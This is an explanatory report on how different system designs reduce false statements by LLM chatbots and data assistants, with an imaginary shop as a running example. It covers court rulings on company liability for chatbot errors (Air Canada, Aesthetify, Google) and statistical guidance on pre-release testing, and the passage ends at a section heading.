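Systems that leave less to the LLM generally make fewer false statements. In the safest ones, ordinary code picks or calculates the facts, and the LLM only words them or isn't used at all. But these systems answer fewer questions and take more work to set up, and some omit facts that the reader needed.

Two requests to an imaginary shop show how the designs differ. In the first, a customer who bought a shirt in a sale asks the chatbot for the refund deadline. The shop allows 30 days from delivery for most goods but 14 for sale items. In the second, a manager asks for last quarter's sales. Customers ordered goods worth £2.4 million and got £0.2 million back in refunds. The shop counts sales after refunds, so the right answer is £2.2 million, down from £2.3 million the quarter before.

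| Design | What an LLM decides when a request arrives |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates and rules | Nothing |
| Rules written by an LLM | Nothing, though it wrote the rules earlier |
| Figures inserted by code | The wording, and often which figures to mention |
| RAG with citations | What to take from the documents, and the wording |
| Database querying | Which data to use and how to combine them |
| Draft, check and revise | The draft and the corrections |
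| Abstention and transfer | Sometimes, whether to answer at all |

### Fixed templates and rules

For the customer, a rule looks up the order, finds that the shirt was a sale item, adds 14 days to the delivery date and puts the result into a template. For the manager, another rule adds up the quarter's orders and subtracts the refunds. Bad data or a faulty rule can still produce a false statement. The system can also answer the wrong question, because customers write in their own words and software has to work out what they want.

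*Solving the Task but Not the Problem* (Braun, 2026) describes how a company that manages consumers' energy contracts introduced software to sort customers' emails by topic and suggest reply templates. Staff confirmed the software's choice of topic for 9,321 emails and changed it for 1,545 (14%). They could correct these mistakes before replying, but a chatbot that sent its templates automatically would have given some of those customers accurate information that didn't answer their question.

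The main drawback of templates is their limited coverage. The five common topics made up only 56% of 1,300 consecutive emails, and none of the other topics came up more than ten times. Staff wrote 54% of their replies without a template. The company could have written more templates, but each new one would have applied to very few emails.

### Rules that an LLM writes

An LLM can write the rules once, before the system goes into use. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) divided the job among several LLM agents, each with its own instructions. One designs a program, another writes it, and a third supplies test cases. The software then runs the program, an LLM judges the resulting texts, and another agent decides what to rewrite. The finished programs average 168 lines and run without an LLM.

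The researchers tested such programs on WebNLG, in which a system turns a few facts, such as Chopin's birthplace and year of birth, into text. Six experts checked 100 texts from each of three systems. They found no hallucinations in the texts from a program that GPT-4.1 wrote. When Llama 3.3 wrote the texts directly, 5% contained a major hallucination and 7% a minor one, such as a misspelled name. These two systems each omitted facts in 6% of texts.

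Finding no errors in 100 texts doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If 3% of the program's texts contained hallucinations, a sample of 100 would include none of them about one time in 20. An LLM judge found unsupported facts in 2.9% of the program's texts on the full test set, compared with 4.4% of Llama's, though some of these findings may be the judge's mistakes.

The program is also fast and easy to repair. It wrote the whole test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics card. Two programmers took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code behind a highlighted word. They also corrected every omission the experts had found, nearly always within five minutes. In the shop's program, a programmer could find the line that adds up the orders and see that it ignores refunds, but would recognise this as a mistake only if they knew how the company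 defines sales.

This design produces less flexible text. On test data with swapped names from a 2024 research contest, an LLM judge rated 52% of the program's texts grammatical, compared with 82% of Llama's. Some programs also crashed on a new dataset that used a different date format. However, an earlier, simpler version of the method produced text that scored higher on standard quality measures than the same LLM's own writing (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*).

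### An LLM writes the text and code inserts the figures

In this design, the model writes a placeholder, such as NET_SALES_Q3, wherever a figure belongs, and code replaces it with the value from the database, so the model can't mistype the figure. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on basketball reports. More than 99.5% of the placeholders referred to the right field. In some settings, up to 4% of the reports had a placeholder that the code couldn't fill, and the reports resembled journalists' reports slightly less than the models' ordinary writing did.

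A sentence can be false even when code inserts the figures. If sales fell to £2.2 million, the model might write that they "rose" to that amount. It might also use the placeholder for orders in a sentence about sales, and the code would then insert £2.4 million.

*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of reversal happens. Two models each reported 30 clinical trial findings twice, giving 120 reports for each method. Each finding was an increase or a decrease. In the most restrictive method, code builds a list of permitted claims, fixing the numbers, the direction and how strongly the report may state each one. Code then prints the claims, and the LLM writes only the text that connects them. The last column comes from a separate test on longer reports about brain scans.

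| Method | Reversed the finding | Left the direction unclear | Seconds per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM writes freely | 14 | 3 | 112 |
| LLM cites the evidence | 6 | 12 | Not reported |
| LLM drafts, then checks | 11 | 11 | 295 |
| LLM picks figures for a template | 17 | 1 | 124 |
| Code fixes the claims first | 0 | 4 | 77 |

Letting the model pick figures for a template didn't prevent reversals. Fixing the claims first prevented them all, although the comparison favoured this method because its code received the correct direction in advance. That would be realistic for a sales report, where code can easily work out that £2.2 million is less than £2.3 million and print "fell". The method was also the fastest, because the model had less to write. But developers have to define the permitted claims for each kind of report, and the report can't include anything outside that list, even if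 it's interesting.

### Choosing the content before writing

A less strict hybrid separates choosing the content from writing it, but uses language models for both. DCU-ADAPT-modPB, a system from Dublin City University, first uses a small model to order and group the facts. The LLMs GPT-4 and Mistral then turn the groups into sentences. *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task* (Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of the system's English texts on a scale from 1 to 7.

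| | Avoiding additions | Avoiding omissions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.73 | 5.57 | 6.25 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.62 | 5.33 | 6.12 |
| LLM average | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.93 |

The system came close to the human average on avoiding additions but was below both averages on avoiding omissions. The differences are small. The researchers inspected the intermediate steps and found that the first model had sometimes dropped facts before the writing began, so the second stage couldn't include them. If the same thing happened in the manager's report, it might correctly give sales of £2.2 million but not mention that they had fallen.

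*A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, 2026) found a similar trade-off. Six LLMs wrote short highlights of books from descriptions and customer reviews. In the end-to-end version, the LLM received all the material for a book. In the pipeline version, software first removed short or inconsistent reviews and selected the sentences relevant to a theme, and the LLM saw only those. An LLM judge rated 77.4% of the pipeline's highlights fully faithful, compared with 73.8% of the end-to-end ones. But when the judge had a preference between the two versions, it chose the end-to-end one 63% of the time, mostly because it was more informative.

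The pipeline reduced unsupported claims from 13.9% to 10.1% but didn't reduce contradictions of the source. It gave no clear benefit for narrow topics, such as whether a novel appeared as a serial. Faithfulness depended more on the model family than on the design. No people rated the highlights, so readers' preferences might differ. The faithfulness scores also didn't count omissions.

### RAG with citations

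Suppose the shop's chatbot searches the help pages and finds the general returns policy. It answers that the customer has 30 days and links to that page. The page does say 30 days, but the rule for sale items is on another page, which the search missed. The customer will probably send the shirt back too late.

Citations can make such errors easier to find, but they don't prevent them. In Fan and colleagues' test, among the methods that let an LLM write the findings, the one with citations had the fewest reversals. The tradeoff may have been vagueness, since 12 of its 120 reports left the direction unclear, compared with three when the LLM wrote freely.

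Experience in workplaces has been less encouraging. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month trial in which 55 employees, in jobs such as support and compliance, used an assistant that cited internal documents. They liked its fluent answers but often found wrong citations, references they couldn't trace and unsupported claims. The paper gives no error rate, but models with web search had similar problems in the HalluHard test.

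A link to an exact value is more useful than a link to a long page. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues showed people which field each figure came from, checking took 20% less time on average. For the refund deadline, the chatbot could show the customer the sentence it relied on. If that sentence includes the exception, as in "30 days, except for sale items", the customer will notice the problem.

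### Letting an LLM query the database

To answer the manager, an LLM can write a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The database does the arithmetic, which removes one common source of error. But a query that adds up all the quarter's orders will run without an error message and return £2.4 million. As *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) explains, the model in such cases usually picks the wrong column or definition rather than inventing the number, and the database correctly calculates the sum from that choice.

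Wrong filters seem to be the most common problem. A filter is the part of a query that selects which records to count. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), 129 of 288 queries with errors of meaning had a wrong filter. Such a query might count cancelled orders, or use calendar quarters when the company's financial year starts in February.

Companies often define such terms in internal documents that models haven't seen in training. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,066 real business questions and the rules needed to answer them. The models tested were leading ones from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The best system answered 6.8% of questions correctly without the company's documents and 15.9% with them. Giving it just the relevant rules raised this to 21.4%, so finding the right rules was only part of the difficulty. On a sample of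 212 questions, human experts given the same rules got 84% right.

These questions were unusually hard, and many needed long queries. In Ganz and Perigaud (2026), *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, models did much better on 11 questions about an insurance company, each asked 20 times. Ganz and Perigaud work for dbt Labs, which sells a "semantic layer", a set of definitions that staff write once for measures such as net sales. With this layer, the LLM only has to pick a measure and the categories to break it down by, and code writes the query.

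After the researchers added some well-organised tables to the database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 90% of answers right when writing its own SQL and 98.2% when using the semantic layer. GPT-5.3 Codex got 84.1% with SQL and 100% with the semantic layer. Before that, the semantic layer couldn't answer three of the 11 questions. It returned an error message for these, whereas failed SQL queries tended to produce plausible wrong numbers. dbt Labs, which ran the test, has a product to sell, but it published the code so other people can rerun the test.

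*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) presents a stricter system and tests it on questions from the same insurance collection. The LLM chooses from a short list of approved terms and relationships, and code compiles those choices into SQL. Over 114 runs (38 questions, three times each), the system gave 113 right answers and declined to answer once. When the same LLM wrote SQL directly, it gave 29 wrong answers and never declined.

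That comparison overstates the stricter system's advantage. Ai developed the system while looking at the test questions, and the system had business definitions that the direct method lacked. Ai also excluded six questions after seeing the results, mostly because of faults in the reference answers or the database software. With all 44 questions included, the stricter system answered 38 correctly every time, and the direct method answered 22 correctly every time.

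A menu also can't stop the model from choosing "orders" when the manager means "sales". In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) proposes that the system state the question in plain language and wait for the user to confirm it before calculating. The manager might see "Value of orders, July to September, before refunds" and correct it. This adds a step to every request, and a hurried manager may confirm without reading. Wu bases the design on a system he led at Apple from 2021 to 2024 but gives no accuracy figures.

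Even a nearly correct number may come from the wrong source. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked an online marketplace's internal data assistant 50 questions, three times each. When they asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before, one answer was within about 0.3% of the right figures but used a table the company doesn't treat as authoritative. With the stronger of two models, the assistant used different tables or interpreted the question differently between repetitions for 41 of the 50 questions. A manager who asked the same question twice could therefore get two different sales figures from unchanged data.

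### Draft, check and revise

An LLM can also check its own draft against the data and correct it. In Fan and colleagues' test, this took more than twice as long as writing freely and only reduced reversed findings from 14 to 11. The revised reports on brain scans also varied the most from run to run, because rewriting added new material. In a report for the manager, a revision might correct "rose" to "fell" but add an unsupported reason for the fall.

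Revision works better when the model gets information it didn't have while drafting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 11.6% of the EntSQL questions correctly in a single attempt with the company's documents. It answered 15.9% correctly in Claude Code, a tool that lets it run a query, see the result and try again. But running a query mainly reveals crashes and odd results, so a wrong but plausible sales figure, such as £2.4 million, can go unnoticed.

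Fixed rules can catch errors that look plausible. For example, a rule could reject any sales query that doesn't subtract refunds. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), models that wrote valid SQL still gave wrong business numbers in most of their answers. Most of the improvement came from adding fixed rules and checks rather than using a larger model. When the checks in Ai's system rejected a plan, the software told the model why and started again. This happened in ten of the 114 runs, and nine of the second attempts gave a correct answer. But someone has to think of each rule in advance. An LLM can do the checking instead, but it will miss some errors and flag some correct statements.

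### Declining and passing the request to a person

If the shirt's delivery date is missing from the records, the chatbot should tell the customer that it can't work out the deadline and pass the question to staff. Wu distinguishes two ways to build this. A system can decline any request that doesn't match a question it has rules for, or it can produce an answer and estimate whether it is reliable. The first approach needs no confidence estimate but turns away many reasonable requests. The second can cover more, but developers have to choose a confidence threshold, usually by testing it on questions with reference answers, which may themselves be wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* estimates that for 17.5% of 508 test questions, the reference query expressed the question less accurately than the model's query did.

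Published measurements of how often live support chatbots decline to answer are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from Kolli and colleagues' internal assistant, which shows that caution can greatly reduce how often a system answers. With the faster model, the assistant gave up early in 73% of runs and answered from real data in only 21%. With the stronger model, it never gave up early and answered from real data in 73% of runs, but it took an average of 119 seconds instead of 41. The stronger model also made implausible numerical claims in 16 of 150 runs, compared with 3 for the faster model, partly because the faster model gave so few answers.

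Passing requests on to staff also takes up their time. At Braun's energy company, staff took an average of between 2 minutes 25 seconds and 3 minutes 19 seconds to deal with an email, depending on the period. If a chatbot received 1,000 questions a day and transferred 20% of them, staff would need 8 to 11 hours a day to answer those 200 at that speed.

Customers may have to wait for those answers. Before the company's software began ranking emails by urgency, the average wait for a first reply was about 300 minutes. Afterwards, urgent emails got a reply 33 minutes sooner, but the wait for low-priority ones rose from 300 to 491 minutes. More emails were also arriving by then, which may explain part of the increase. A customer on the last day of a refund period could miss the deadline in the slower queue, so the chatbot should pass on the deadline with the question if it knows it.

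### Rules, or LLMs with tools?

Some developers hold that systems should use rules to report exact data. Wu argues that a system that is right 85% of the time is no use to someone who can't tell which answers are wrong. In 2023, Reiter reported that everyone he had recently asked, in universities and companies, recommended analysing the data outside the LLM and giving the LLM only the results to write up.

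Others think that LLMs with tools are now accurate enough for many jobs and much cheaper to set up. On dbt Labs' original insurance tables, the accuracy of SQL written by LLMs rose from 33% in 2023 to 65% in early 2026, and the models have improved since. An LLM can also attempt questions that nobody planned for. Ai, who built one of the strictest systems, accepts that having an LLM write SQL directly may be better for simple questions, ad hoc databases and subjects with few formal definitions, because a strict system's definitions and code take so much work. But few people have measured how much each design costs to build, so the argument about cost rests mostly on developers' experience.

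Much of the disagreement arises because people have different users in mind. An analyst who reads the query can see that it ignores refunds and correct it in a minute, but the manager sees only the result, £2.4 million, and can't tell that refunds are missing. If that number is going into a report for the board, an error message would be better than a plausible mistake.

Rules also take less work to write than they used to, because LLMs can now write many of them. Lango and Dušek's agents wrote whole report generators, and an LLM wrote the three extra tables that let dbt Labs' semantic layer answer every question in its test. Questions about refund deadlines and quarterly sales come up constantly, so it makes sense for the shop to have an LLM help write the rules, have someone who knows the business check them, and let code supply the answers. For a one-off question, such as whether people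 who return shoes also return shirts, an analyst with an LLM that writes SQL would be quicker.

Ganz and Perigaud recommend using predefined measures where they exist and free SQL for everything else. The manager then needs to know which method produced a number, because results from both will look equally reliable on the screen.

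## Who is responsible when a chatbot misinforms a customer?

In the best-known rulings so far, the company that offered the software to the public was held responsible for the software's statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to compensate a passenger misinformed by its chatbot. In May 2026 one German court ordered a clinic to stop its chatbot's false claims, and another ordered Google to stop false claims in its AI summaries. Each claimant had to prove different things because the legal grounds differed. Higher courts could still overturn both German decisions.

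### Air Canada's refund advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the real policy, which was that Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

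Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), says a claimant must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result. An airline owes its customers a duty of care, and the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

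Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is responsible for everything there. The airline also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed too.

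The tribunal made two addition errors in calculating the award, and each cost Moffatt C$10. Moffatt paid C$794.98 and C$845.38, which add up to C$1,640.36, but the tribunal gave the total as C$1,630.36. It also gave the reduced outbound fare as C$474.23, although the amounts it listed (C$380, C$62.12 and C$22.11) add up to C$464.23. As a result, it awarded C$650.88 in damages instead of C$670.88. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

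The finding of negligence rests on little evidence, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. He also cites a report that the chatbot didn't use AI. If so, the case was about a conventional program, and courts have long held companies to what such programs do. Sookman mentions a decision from the early 1970s in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal made by its computer.

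### A clinic's invented specialists

Aesthetify is a German company that offers beauty treatments such as Botox. In April 2025, its website's chatbot answered yes when asked whether the two managing directors, who appear in public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that don't exist in Germany. Both men are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. Aesthetify had never claimed otherwise on its web pages. It had advertised the real specialist titles of other doctors at the clinic, so the model may have attributed those titles to the directors.

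A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The company switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer such questions neutrally and a filter that blocks the German word for a medical specialist. It admitted that the answers were false but refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat them, and the association sued.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on 12 May 2026. Germany's Unfair Competition Act bans misleading commercial practices, including false claims about a business's qualifications. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers were not the company's conduct. The court held that a company can act through software if the company has enough influence over it. According to the law firm Härting, the judges saw the new instruction and filter as evidence of that influence.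 The fix counted against Aesthetify because it showed that the company could have controlled these answers from the start.

Aesthetify also argued that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own accurate texts. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), this made no difference because the company would be responsible even if all the data were correct. So a business can't defend itself by showing that its documents were right and the chatbot's answer was wrong.

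Under German law, the operator of an online marketplace is liable for a seller's violation only if it neglected a duty to check. The Hamm court refused to apply this more lenient standard to Aesthetify because a chatbot is not a third party. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even under that standard, because people considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist. The company should therefore have expected the question and made sure the chatbot answered it correctly before launch. The court did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

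The company must stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It must also pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because the case raised new legal questions. In June 2026, CMS listed the judgment as not final.

### Google's summaries of a publisher

The Munich case was about a search engine, and the claimants sued over false statements about themselves, not as customers who had relied on them. Google shows AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It then accused the publisher and a subsidiary of luring customers into subscriptions and often changing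 names to make themselves hard to identify. The model had mixed them up with other companies.

The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. On 10 February, the same search still produced similar text.

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, because they evaluated the search results in new words and under new headings, and ended with advice. Above all, they contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers.

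Google relied on two earlier decisions of the Federal Court of Justice. The 2018 decision requires a search engine to act on a link only after someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody can vet the whole web. A 2013 decision limited liability for suggested search terms in a similar way. The Munich judges answered that Google can at least compare its own summary with the pages behind it. They also saw a gap in the law if Google were not liable, because the publishers couldn't sue the linked websites for accusations those sites had never made.

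That comparison would check faithfulness, but faithfulness alone would not have cleared Google of responsibility. Some of the accusations, such as the claim that the publishers didn't unlock digital content after payment, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that anonymous reviews didn't show the accusations to be true, and that Google had made the accusations its own by restating them. The legal standard was therefore real-world accuracy.

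The publishers lost on two points. The overview had named a debt collection company they supposedly worked with. The court didn't consider that damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to show it was false, and they hadn't. They also objected to a claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way, but neither overview contained that claim, and the court would not ban a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Under German law, a company can object to an unstated factual claim only if the text forces readers to infer it, so some context errors may escape this kind of legal claim.

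Google has to pay 80% of the court costs. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the company said the vast majority of its overviews were accurate and that it would appeal. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* notes that the decision is only a preliminary injunction, so a court would have to re-examine the case in full proceedings unless Google accepts the result.

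### What each claimant had to prove

| | Air Canada | Aesthetify | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A customer | A consumer association | The companies described |
| Legal basis | Negligent misrepresentation | Unfair competition law | A company's right to its reputation |
| Falsity | Customer had to prove it | Undisputed | Google had to show that damaging factual claims were true |
| Carelessness | Required | Not required | Not required |
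| Reliance | Required, and it had to be reasonable | Enough that the claim could sway a consumer's decision | Not required |
| Financial loss | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Result | C$812.02 | Order to stop, and €260 | Order to stop most of the claims |

Moffatt had the most to prove but was the only claimant to receive damages. A patient who had chosen Aesthetify because of the invented titles would get nothing from the Hamm order and would need a separate claim. However, the German route can be used against errors that few customers would take to a tribunal, such as a wrong £15 fee. An association can act as soon as it sees the false answer, even if nobody has paid the fee yet.

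DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without fault. That describes the Hamm ruling well. The Canadian tribunal did require negligence, but it found it based on little more than a wrong answer and a correct web page. A company with good testing records would have a better argument under the Canadian rule than under the German ones. Nobody knows how much testing would be enough in Canada, though, because Air Canada didn't raise the question before the tribunal.

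Google's remark about the vast majority of its overviews would not help under any of these rules. A court has to decide whether one statement was false and who is responsible for it, so the owner of a chatbot that is right 99.9% of the time can still lose a case over one false answer.

### Why a link or a warning did not help

All three companies argued that people could have checked. Air Canada pointed to its link, but had no answer when the tribunal asked why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe.

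Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

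Aesthetify claimed that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The Hamm judges found no evidence for this. They thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that a company would be unlikely to install a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. In the experiments described earlier, citations increased trust even when they were broken or random, which supports the judges' doubt that customers would follow links.

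None of these rulings settles whether a clear warning next to the answer would protect a company from liability. As Sookman notes, Air Canada doesn't seem to have relied on any disclaimer in its website's terms. The Munich court found nothing in the overviews to suggest that they might be unreliable. Google now ends them with a small grey note that AI responses may include mistakes, but TCI Law points out that it's unclear from the judgment whether the note was there in January. The firm doubts that such an inconspicuous note is enough and suggests a prominent one at the top.

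A prominent warning might help Google more than it would help a clinic or an airline. People can use a search engine without the overview, and they know that the web contains false information. A customer who asks a company about its own refund policy is asking the one source that should know the answer. The Hamm court rejected the argument that consumers expect errors, so a warning that "answers may be wrong" would probably not have helped Aesthetify.

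Instead of adding a warning, a company can limit what its software outputs. TCI Law considers a model that never generates a negative statement about any company. This would protect Google from lawsuits, but someone who asked whether a suspicious email was a scam would get no useful answer. Aesthetify's filter has a similar drawback on a smaller scale, since it presumably stops the chatbot from naming the clinic's real specialists.

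### How far the rulings reach

The Canadian tribunal handles claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. It decided Moffatt's case on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but lawyers cite it often because there are few others to cite and its reasoning about websites is hard to fault.

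Companies that object to AI-generated text don't always win, even in Germany. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company claimed trade mark infringement and unfair competition over AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. On 1 June, the court refused an injunction.

As of June 2026, DLA Piper's lawyers knew of no comparable US decision, though people had sued AI companies for defamation and for harm to mental health. In California, AB 316, a law passed in 2025, prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable.

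The rulings also don't settle how a company and its supplier should share the cost. In Hamm, Aesthetify was responsible to the public for its contractor's work, but whether it could recover money from the contractor would depend on their contract. Generated reports raise the same question between supplier and client. Deloitte refunded the Australian government by agreement, so the refund set no precedent.

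### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. A provider whose chatbot identifies itself as an AI has met this requirement even if the chatbot then gives the wrong refund deadline. The Munich court found that the Act allowed the publishers to complain to a supervisory authority but gave them no claim of their own against Google. It also found that the Act did not affect their rights under national law.

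Customers have to rely on general consumer law for protection against inaccurate chatbot answers. That law mostly predates chatbots and makes no exception for them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The commission can take companies to court under it, but individual customers can't. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans false or misleading information that is likely to change a consumer's decision, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The British ban and the German one that Aesthetify broke are based on the same EU directive, so a British court might find the Hamm court's reasoning persuasive, although it wouldn't have to follow it.

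New York City has proposed rules specifically for automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the city's consumer protection department published the proposal on 20 October 2026 and that the mayor's administration calls the rules the first of their kind in the country. Businesses would have to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine. The rules would cover old-fashioned phone menus as well as AI.

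The proposal also covers wrong answers. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a business would commit a deceptive practice if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gave people irrelevant or wrong information. If customers had no way to reach a person, the city would presume a violation unless the business proved otherwise. The business could comply by offering a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait, or an alternative such as a callback or an email address when no one is available. The rules were still a proposal in early November, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026).

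The word "repeatedly" suggests that the city is more concerned with customers who get stuck than with a single false answer like Air Canada's. Access to a person would not necessarily have helped Moffatt, who phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the discount would be. The employee gave a fare of about C$380 each way, and there is no evidence that either of them mentioned applying for the discount after the flight.

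## What should be checked before release and during use?

No test can prove that a system will never give a wrong answer. An organisation therefore has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept, test whether the system stays within that limit, and keep checking once people are using it. The work can go in this order:

1. List the kinds of statement the system may make and the harm each could do if it were wrong.
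2. Set a tolerable error rate for each kind.
3. Test the system on fresh cases from the organisation's own data.
4. Decide which statements a person must approve.
5. Release the system in stages.
6. Check a sample of its live output.
7. Correct errors and tell the people who received them.
8. Test again whenever the model, the prompt or the data change.

### Which errors matter most

Suppose the imaginary shop's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day. Staff can sort old customer emails by subject and consider what a customer would lose from a wrong answer on each subject. The limits below are examples, since every organisation has to choose its own.

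| Subject | Harm if the answer is wrong | Answers a day | Tolerable error rate | Wrong answers a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, sizes, delivery areas | A wasted trip or an exchange | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Refund deadlines and amounts | The price of the goods | 490 | 0.1% | About 0.5 |
| Whether a garment contains latex | An allergic reaction | 10 | As near zero as possible | 0 |

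The shop can check whether an error limit is reasonable by multiplying the number of answers by the error rate and the average harm per wrong answer. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs a customer £1 on average, 95 wrong answers a day cost customers £95. If a wrong refund deadline costs £100, a 1% error rate would cost customers £490 a day, so the shop needs a stricter limit for refund deadlines.

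The list should also state what each answer must include, because an answer about refunds that omits the rule for sale items can do as much harm as a false one. For GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service scores factual completeness separately from factual accuracy. It also measures how often the chatbot answers and how consistent it is. It aims for each change to improve at least one criterion without making another worse. Otherwise, developers could raise the accuracy score by having the chatbot decline every hard question.

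### How many answers to check

Published tests are a poor substitute for an organisation's own cases, partly because models may already have been exposed to the tests. Dušek cites a finding that more than 200 language-processing benchmarks leaked to ChatGPT through its web interface in its first year. The shop should use recent customer questions, including their typing errors, and have staff write down the right answers before they see the chatbot's.

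Suppose staff check *n* answers, picked at random, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean answers still allow an error rate of 1%, or 100 wrong answers a day at 10,000 a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, staff would need about 3,000 clean answers.

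Each error they find raises the limit, so they have to check more answers to show the same thing.

| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Answers needed to show less than 1% | Answers needed to show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 | 10,500 |

A system's true error rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass reliably. If the rate is 0.05%, half the limit for refunds, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 answers will all be right. Before the test begins, the shop should choose the sample size and the number of errors it will allow. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to keep adding answers until the result looks good.

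The formula assumes that the checkers notice every error. If they notice 85%, about what one trained person managed on basketball reports, finding no errors in 300 answers still allows for an error rate of 1.2%. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. When a single rule produces every refund deadline, checking 300 deadlines for full-price goods only tests the same few lines of code repeatedly and reveals nothing about sale items. Developers of a rule-based system should therefore test every branch of the rules. With an LLM, developers should also check a large random sample of answers, because it may answer similar questions differently.

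#### Why rare topics need their own samples

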